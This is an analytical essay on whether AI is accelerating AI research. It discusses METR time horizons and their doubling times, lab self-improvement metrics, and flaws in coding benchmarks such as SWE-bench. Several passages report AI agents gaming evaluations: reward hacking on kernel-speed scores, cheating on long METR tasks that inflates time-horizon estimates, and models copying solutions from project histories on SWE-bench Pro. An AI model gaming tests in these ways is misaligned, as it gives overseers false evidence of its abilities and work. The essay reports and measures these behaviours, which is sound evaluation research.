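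Small changes can still add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ideas made it a further 1.5 times as fast. An agent that never had a deep idea could in principle have done much of this work, although many of the early records came from adopting techniques that researchers elsewhere had already developed.

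By March, agents had contributed to four of the records, each alongside a person. METR rated all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but found them similar to recent human ones. One agent discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. The records don't include failed attempts or the amount of computing power the agents used, so a laboratory can't use them to judge whether agents are a cheaper way to find improvements. METR estimated that a 1 per cent speed-up costs about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, The Decoder reports. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

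### What the laboratories' figures count

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on OpenAI's RSI Index in July 2026, up from 41.7 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The index combines tests based on real research work, including debugging, writing faster kernels and improving another model. Even a model that scored 100 per cent might not be able to build its own successor. The gains were uneven. Scores rose from 29.3 to 61.1 per cent on the kernel test and from 2.65 to 9.69 on a test based on NanoGPT. Terra, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 14.5 on the NanoGPT test, so a higher index score does not mean that a model is better at every kind of research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

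OpenAI also announced that Sol had post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the family, from a brief prompt. An employee, Jason Liu, later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that the work would have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Sol therefore did a useful part of the work of producing Luna, but it did not invent a better training method.

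In September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as an agent that can complete clearly specified research under a person's direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days. The definition doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on or working unsupervised. Researchers still often had to step in on longer tasks. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

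According to Anthropic, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. AI's share of the resulting progress could be smaller than 26 per cent if people hand over routine jobs first, or larger if those jobs were holding up the rest of the work. The rise is more striking than the level, but some of it may be a one-time gain from staff learning to delegate.

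Anthropic has also compared agents with people on research problems that have a numerical target. On one, its agents recovered 97 per cent of a gap in performance, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. That is roughly ten times the hours two people work in a week, but this might not matter to a laboratory, which can run the agents at the same time.

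In another Anthropic test, models try to speed up code that trains a small model. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports an average speed-up of threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The models have clearly improved, but code that can run 52 times as fast has a lot of waste in it, and code that a company already relies on may have much less. In 2025, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models propose and test changes to code, on software for training Gemini. It made one important calculation 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent (METR, 2026). Gemini had helped to speed up its own training, but the change saved less than a day in a three-month run.

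### Flawed scores and costly checks

All these systems keep whatever scores best, so they also keep changes that exploit a flaw in the score, which researchers call reward hacking. To measure it, Srikanth and colleagues had agents write faster kernels and then put the kernels into real training runs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or delivered less than half of the expected speed-up.

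The starting agent did this in 55 per cent of 38 cases, the final agent in 32 per cent and the human-built agent in 39 per cent. The drop between the starting and final agents is encouraging because AIDE² had not selected for it. But the final agent did this in only three fewer cases than the human-built one, and almost a third of its kernels still failed the test.

Judging agents on results they can't see helps. AIDE² shows each research agent one set of results and judges it on another. About a quarter of the working rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best on the visible results, so a loop that used only those results would probably have kept them.

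A hidden test can still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, accepts a fix if it passes automatic tests. METR asked people who maintain such software to review fixes written by agents, and they would have rejected about half of those that passed, according to METR's *Notes*. Cheating can also make a measurement almost meaningless. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours counting cheating attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours counting them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, according to R&D World.

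Testing an idea reliably can take more time and resources than producing it. In AI4AI-Bench, scoring a submission could take three times as long as writing it. In AIDE², testing the rewrites took far more resources than proposing them. Tests that use fewer resources are noisier, and one lucky score can lead the loop to build on a useless rewrite and reject good ones that fail to match its inflated score. Repeating each test ten times would cut the noise only about threefold. As agents make ideas easier to produce, laboratories may therefore use a growing share of their computing power to find out which ones work.

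### Whether discoveries have sped up

If agents were already finding many improvements, those improvements might show up in public records of discoveries. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for a change in the pace of discoveries since January, whether or not AI was credited.

Cunningham and Rush found a sharp rise in reports of security flaws. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 flaws by early August, compared with six in all of 2025, and AI had found at least 18 of the 39. Mathematics had probably sped up too, although Cunningham and Rush thought the evidence was weak. AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists. They found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field closest to AI research, where they tracked seven measures. These included the NanoGPT record, the strength of the chess program Stockfish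 and the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger.

Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best known exponent for matrix multiplication by a total of only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large. In November, it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859, came the same month. That problem is on three of the five lists that Cunningham and Rush used.

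Their finding on mathematics now looks too cautious, and one of their seven algorithm measures has jumped. The jump does not mean that AI training has become cheaper, because the exponent describes how the amount of computation grows for extremely large matrices and may make no difference at the sizes neural networks use. But mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades, so it is hard to argue that AI can produce only shallow ideas. The bigger difference between mathematics and AI research may be how easily results can be checked. A computer can verify a formal proof, while a new training algorithm needs expensive experiments, and a good result in a small model may not hold in a large one.

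Secrecy may also hide progress in algorithms, because AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves. Anthropic limits how much Fable 5 helps with requests aimed at building frontier models, such as work on pretraining systems, so outsiders may get less research help from it than the company's own staff do. Public records could therefore stay flat for some time after research inside the laboratories speeds up.

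## Task time horizons and their doubling times

Outsiders can test the models a laboratory releases, even if it keeps its training methods secret. METR's time horizon expresses the results of these tests in hours of human work. It has grown exponentially since 2019. If AI progress were speeding itself up, the horizon's doubling time should shrink.

### From human hours to a model's score

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. Its January 2026 test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person needs two hours and another needs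 eight, the task counts as four hours long.

An AI agent then attempts each task several times. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and staff review successes that look like cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is equivalent to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ˢ)

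Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *s* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and *s* is about 0.6. On this curve, its chance of success is 82 per cent on a one-hour task and 40 per cent on a 24-hour task.

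A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

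Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### Success four times out of five

The same curve gives the task length at which a model should succeed 80 per cent of the time. That figure is more useful to someone who can't easily check an agent's work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data, with 95 per cent ranges.

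| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
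| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 drew attention because it doubled the previous record for the 50 per cent time horizon. Its 80 per cent horizon was only four minutes longer than GPT-5.2's, and shorter than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But over a longer period the two horizons have grown at much the same pace. Both grew nearly fourfold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and METR has found the same for the trend as a whole.

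### Three months or four

Comparing two models gives a rough doubling time. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. 23 months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. That is 180 times as long, or about 7.5 doublings, so the horizon doubled roughly every three months.

METR's fitted line since 2023 shows slower growth than a calculation that starts with Claude 3 Opus. Its latest doubling time is about 129 days, a little over four months, with a range of 104 to 158 days. Most of the gap comes from the starting point. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 could already handle 4-minute tasks in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus did no better a year later, so starting with it leaves out a year without improvement. Counted from GPT-4, the same 7.5 doublings take 35 months, or 4.7 months each.

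The end point is also uncertain. Given the range for Opus 4.6, the doubling time in the two-point calculation could be from 2.3 to 3.6 months. A line fitted through many models depends less on any one of them.

METR's estimates of the doubling time vary with the period and the tasks. Its original paper, from March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, compared doubling times on the old tasks with those on an enlarged suite. The table gives doubling times in days.

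| Estimate | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 196 | 165 (129–211) | 109 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 | 131 (107–161) | 89 |
| Latest fit | – | 129 (104–158) | – |

The measured doubling time fell by a fifth, from 165 to 131 days, because METR changed the tasks and measured many of the same models again, not because new models were released. Its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, but its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

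### One break or continuing acceleration

A single speed-up could explain why doubling times seem to keep getting shorter in the first two rows of the table, because the periods overlap. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months after that. By the end of 2025, the average doubling time would be 5.1 months since 2019, 3.7 since 2023 and 3.0 since 2024.

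Comparing separate periods is a better test. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025 up to August. This looks like a gradual acceleration, but each of the last two figures depends on only a few models. Epoch AI's statistical search found one break in METR's data, in October 2024. *WeirdML time horizons*, which estimated horizons on a different machine-learning benchmark, found that a single curve fitted models from June 2023 to February 2026 very well. The evidence could therefore fit a gradual acceleration, one break or no break, which cannot be distinguished in short, noisy series, as the earlier comparison of growth curves showed.

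The spring 2026 measurements add little evidence about the trend, because the uncertainty ranges for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely. The time horizon rose by about half a doubling in the two months between the two models, close to the trend of one doubling every four months.

It is also hard to base a forecast on continuing acceleration. In a discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of METR's researchers said the paper did not forecast faster-than-exponential growth because the result would depend too heavily on prior assumptions, such as whether progress speeds up by 10 or 20 per cent per doubling. In the earlier example, where the first doubling took four months, a 10 per cent speed-up each time made the measure infinite after 40 months, whereas a 20 per cent speed-up would do so after only 20.

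One faster-than-exponential forecast has already proved too high. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the forecast, a line in *AI 2027*, reached four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5.2 reached only 66 minutes in December, and even Mythos Preview fell short of four hours the following April. These results count against that line, though a milder acceleration could still fit them.

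### Reinforcement learning and spending more on each task

Even if the pace did change in 2024, coding agents may not have been the cause. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out that year, and companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, which suits tasks like METR's because a program can check the answers.

Reinforcement learning could have produced a one-time gain because it started from a small base. Suppose a laboratory spends 99 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units adds only 9 per cent to the total. Raising it to 100 nearly doubles the original total, and raising it to 1,000 would make the total 11 times the original. The laboratory can make the first increases quickly, but after that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the laboratory's whole computing budget.

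On this account, doubling times should return towards seven months once the easy increases are over. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would still make models' horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have. That would be a large one-time speed-up, and it could happen even if AI had not helped with the research.

Greenblatt had thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring the 50 per cent horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, progress sped up somewhat, without a very large jump. That is equally consistent with a temporary speed-up and a lasting one. Measurements up to April 2026 show no return to seven-month doublings, but they end too early to rule one out.

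Toby Ord has proposed that the cost of running agents is another limit. He argues that much of the recent gain came from letting models use more computing power on each task. If so, progress should slow when agents become too expensive to run, because a company pays for this computing power every time it uses the model but pays for training only once.

Greenblatt replied that spending per task can rise either because the tasks are longer or because the agent costs more relative to a person doing the same work. Suppose one agent completes a one-hour task for $5, and its successor completes a ten-hour task for $50. If a person charges $50 an hour, both agents cost a tenth as much as the person. If the ten-hour task instead cost $300, heavier spending would account for part of the longer horizon. This distinction weakens Ord's argument if it relies on total spending per task. To settle the matter,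 researchers would need to compare models at the same fraction of the human cost.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The best models now complete too many of the hardest tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The lower end of the model's range, 8.5 hours, is still informative, but the upper end, 55 hours, is longer than any task in the suite.

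A single task can now change a model's estimated time horizon by several hours. METR first estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed that estimate to 8 or 20 hours. METR then corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate falls to just over seven hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

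The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's time horizon fall when its results improve. METR tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50 per cent horizon but nearly doubled the 80 per cent horizon, to more than two hours.

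The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, which now matter most. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks probably take less time than METR's figures suggest, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60 per cent reduction.

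In a May report, METR reviewed runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of the recorded successes illegitimate. Because of cheating, its time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing four people, METR's usual number, would cost $32,000, and each would need to be free for a month. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that the existing, incomplete human times took several researcher-years of work, and expects the difficulty to grow exponentially as tasks get longer.

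### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the leading model's time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. Continuing the old trend would have given a little under 20 hours, and she had raised her guess in case the recent pace continued.

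In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by 5 March she thought these numbers were much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours with almost eleven months of the year left. She did not take that figure literally, but the model had also solved, at least once, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Outside the benchmark, agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

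Judging by the central estimates, her first forecast was too cautious, since Mythos Preview passed her low-end figure in April. The second is harder to grade because the longest task in the test suite takes only 30 hours, too short to tell the possible outcomes apart. To get from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every three and a half months. METR's 129-day trend would bring it to about 70 hours, and the 89-day trend to more than 150.

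Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for tasks that long. Splitting a one-hour debugging task among several people hardly helps, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and may be a collection of week-long tasks. An agent that can reliably complete 80 hours of work might therefore be able to manage much larger projects by dividing them up. A slight improvement in capability could then lengthen its horizon sharply, which would look like runaway progress to someone watching only the doubling time.

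Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a smaller irregularity of this kind in METR's existing data. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise evenly among longer tasks either.

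### The case against the graph

The most sweeping criticism is the writer Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the data is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusions. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its staff's professional contacts, and used only about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most would not win, so working slowly could pay better. These people were also unfamiliar with the tasks. When METR compared such contractors with its own engineers on problems from METR's own code, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster.

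Witkin adds that the tasks are tidier than real work. On the messier half of the tasks in METR's original study, no model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. He also suspects that models had seen some answers in training, because many of the tasks or their solutions were public.

METR later answered part of the last objection by recalculating the horizons without the public tasks. For most models, the 50 per cent horizon changed by only 5 to 10 per cent, though Opus 4.6 was a large exception.

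The usual reply to doubts about METR's human completion times is that a constant error does not affect the trend. If every task really takes a fifth as long as METR thinks, every horizon shrinks to a fifth and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the error may not be constant, because experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. In the earlier calculation from 4 minutes to 12 hours, if the first figure is right but the second is five times too long, the doubling time rises from about three months to 4.4. If the second figure is 18 times too long, the doubling time is almost seven months, and the apparent acceleration since 2024 disappears.

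That extreme case takes the largest gap METR found, which was on code its engineers knew well, and applies it only to long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested other errors in the human times, such as leaving out people who failed. Individual horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The study could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, those tasks would look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than METR estimated.

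Nguyen and Fithian's results also support the trend. They scored each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the scores followed METR's published horizons almost exactly. The graph still shows that models have been getting better at tasks of this kind at a roughly exponential rate, so Witkin goes too far in dismissing it altogether, though he has good reason to distrust statements such as "this model can do 12 hours of work".

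That improvement may not carry over to real research. METR says its horizons are closer to what a new employee or freelancer could do than to what an expert does on a familiar project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with data on how AI performs in actual work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the leading model in September, Naam extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for real work was about 12 minutes. The horizon on real work at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

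Naam's comparison is indirect because he inferred the METR figures from ECI scores instead of testing the models on METR's tasks. He also discusses the objection that nobody could complete some of the real requests. But that alone probably wouldn't explain such a large gap, and METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. If the gap is real and growing, the time horizon on tidy tasks could keep doubling every few months while research inside the laboratories speeds up much less.

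METR has begun to test for this. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a wider set of tests. Some of the new tasks take people far longer and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

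## What flat scores on software-engineering benchmarks mean

Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the record for METR's time horizon in February 2026. But on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of coding agents, it scored 80.8 per cent, a tenth of a point less than Opus 4.5 had scored in November, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6 per cent, also in February. Someone who followed only this test could have concluded that coding agents had stopped improving.

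### From a bug report to a score

Each task comes from a bug report or request that developers have already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. One bug, for example, was that the web framework Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code).

A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the human fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

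The original SWE-bench has 2,294 of these tasks, but some had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three checking each one. OpenAI released the 500 that passed this review as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

Scores rose quickly at first. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* lists successive records of 33.4, 49.0, 62.3 and 80.9 per cent by Anthropic's models over about a year and a half. But OpenAI found that the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before February 2026.

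The usual flattening of scores near the top of a test explains only part of this slowdown. The odds of success rose more than eightfold as scores went from 33.4 to 80.9 per cent, or roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, the record would have risen from 74.9 to about 86 per cent in six months.

### Four possible causes

| Cause | Why the score goes flat | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling is reached | Almost no tasks are left to gain | See whether many different models score just below 100 per cent |
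| The tests reject correct answers | The real ceiling is below 100 per cent | Have engineers examine the tasks that strong models keep failing |
| The problems were in the training data | Models already get credit for answers they remember, so better programming adds little | Ask models to reproduce the original fixes, and test them on code they cannot have seen |
| Ability has stalled | New models program no better than old ones | Run old and new models on a harder test |

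In February 2026 the leading models still failed almost a fifth of the tasks, so there seemed to be room for improvement. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the tasks, was a test that required a detail the agent had no way of knowing. One task was to make a code-analysis tool recognise type labels in Python code. The hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the request, so a working solution with a different name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked work that the task didn't describe. In one case, a developer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once, and the tests checked all three fixes although the task described only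 one of the bugs.

The faulty tasks come to about 82, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it was about 84 per cent, and the models were already close to that. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks contained errors. OpenAI got its higher figure by closely reading the tasks that a strong model failed, though it included some that were extremely difficult but not strictly impossible.

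Models sometimes had information that the tasks didn't provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task description never clearly specified, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the record score had risen in six months.

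OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. This shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how many points that added to their scores.

The software used to test a model can also hold its score down. In February, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and environments it used for the benchmark, raised the limits on how much text a model could process, and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed.

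Scores started to climb again in the spring. Opus 4.7 reached 87.6 per cent in April, and Opus 5 reached 97.0 per cent by September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Models from two other companies scored above 96 per cent, and Vals AI stopped testing new models because the benchmark was saturated.

If Vals AI used all 500 tasks with their original tests, Opus 5 passed 485 and failed 15. OpenAI found about 82 of the tasks faulty, so Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of those. It may have become good at guessing what a project's developers would want, or remembered what they did. The rise from 81 to 97 per cent is therefore no easier to interpret than the earlier plateau.

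### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks from the company Scale AI. Scale Labs reported that when the test was introduced, the best model, GPT-5, scored 23.3 per cent on it, while most top models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 52 per cent for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December. Fable 5 reached 80.3 per cent in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The rise from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent took eight months and increased the odds of success about 13-fold.

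That is hard to reconcile with a stall in coding ability. But Scale AI ran the first tests with its own agent software, while most of the later scores come from the companies that built the models. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* gives both kinds of score. The highest in a collection of developers' own results is 89.9 per cent, for Opus 5.5. The highest on Scale AI's standard set-up was 61.5 per cent in September, for a different model. So some of the rise may come from better agent software or larger budgets for each attempt.

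SWE-bench Pro has many of the same faults. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and another by teams of five engineers counted 249.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had already warned about this in February, the day after OpenAI made the recommendation. It describes an audit of 100 random tasks, in which the most common problem was tests that were too easy to pass. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an address. Another used tests copied from before the developers corrected a mistake, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

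If all the broken tasks had rejected correct answers, a model could not have scored much above 70 per cent without cheating, and Fable 5 had already scored higher. Lenient tests explain some of the difference. Cheating may explain some too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

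These faults make the level of the scores unreliable. They cast less doubt on the rise from 23 to 80 per cent, because the same faulty tasks were in the test throughout. Copying could still account for some of the rise, since models could have got better at it over those eight months. SWE-bench Pro is therefore good evidence that agents kept improving while scores on the older test were flat, but poor evidence of how much they improved.

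### FrontierCode

Both SWE-bench tests check whether code works. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, presented a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch, and a patch with any of these scores zero. Smaller faults, such as poor style, only lower the score.

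One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users would see no difference, but if a developer later changed where warnings go, only the first line of these warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer counted this as a reason to refuse the patch.

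Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode, the best result when the benchmark came out. Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent the same month. By October, eight leading models were scoring between 43.9 and 54.6 per cent on version 1.1, and Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its reference solutions change 89 per cent more lines of code on average, and its tasks have 43 per cent more requirements that a patch must meet to pass. Some of these are things a careful programmer would do without being asked, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

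The same eight models scored between 17.7 and 45.5 per cent on the new version. The gap between first and last place grew from 11 points to 28, so models that seemed nearly equal on the old version differed widely. Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 were 7 points apart on version 1.1 and 17 points apart on version 2.0.

Opus 5.5 had the top score in October. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A gain of 3.6 points in two weeks is too little to establish a growth rate, but running models from 2025 on the new tasks would quickly provide one.

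Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private, so models are less likely to have trained on them. But this also makes it hard for outsiders to check for faulty tests, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates that version's quality as "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues also don't give a score for human developers, so a future plateau at 70 per cent could mean that the models had stalled or that few people would do better.

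### What maintainers reject

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' passing patches. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

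The reviewers also saw 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore scored the agents relative to that figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. Even the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the score from automatic tests.

Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the bug. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer objects. METR thinks better instructions might prevent many of the rejections. But it also told reviewers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

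For the pace of progress, whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is changing matters more than its size. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the gap seemed to shrink. METR reasonably calls this weak evidence.

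A widening percentage-point gap between the share of patches that pass the tests and the share that maintainers would accept may not mean that quality is falling behind. If maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass, then when the pass rate rises from 40 to 80 per cent, the share of acceptable patches rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Both rates have doubled, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 40.

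The share of passing patches that are good enough is a more useful measure. It can be calculated from a newer Snorkel AI benchmark, which reports how often a model passes the tests and how often its solution also meets standards of design and taste. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives the results from July.

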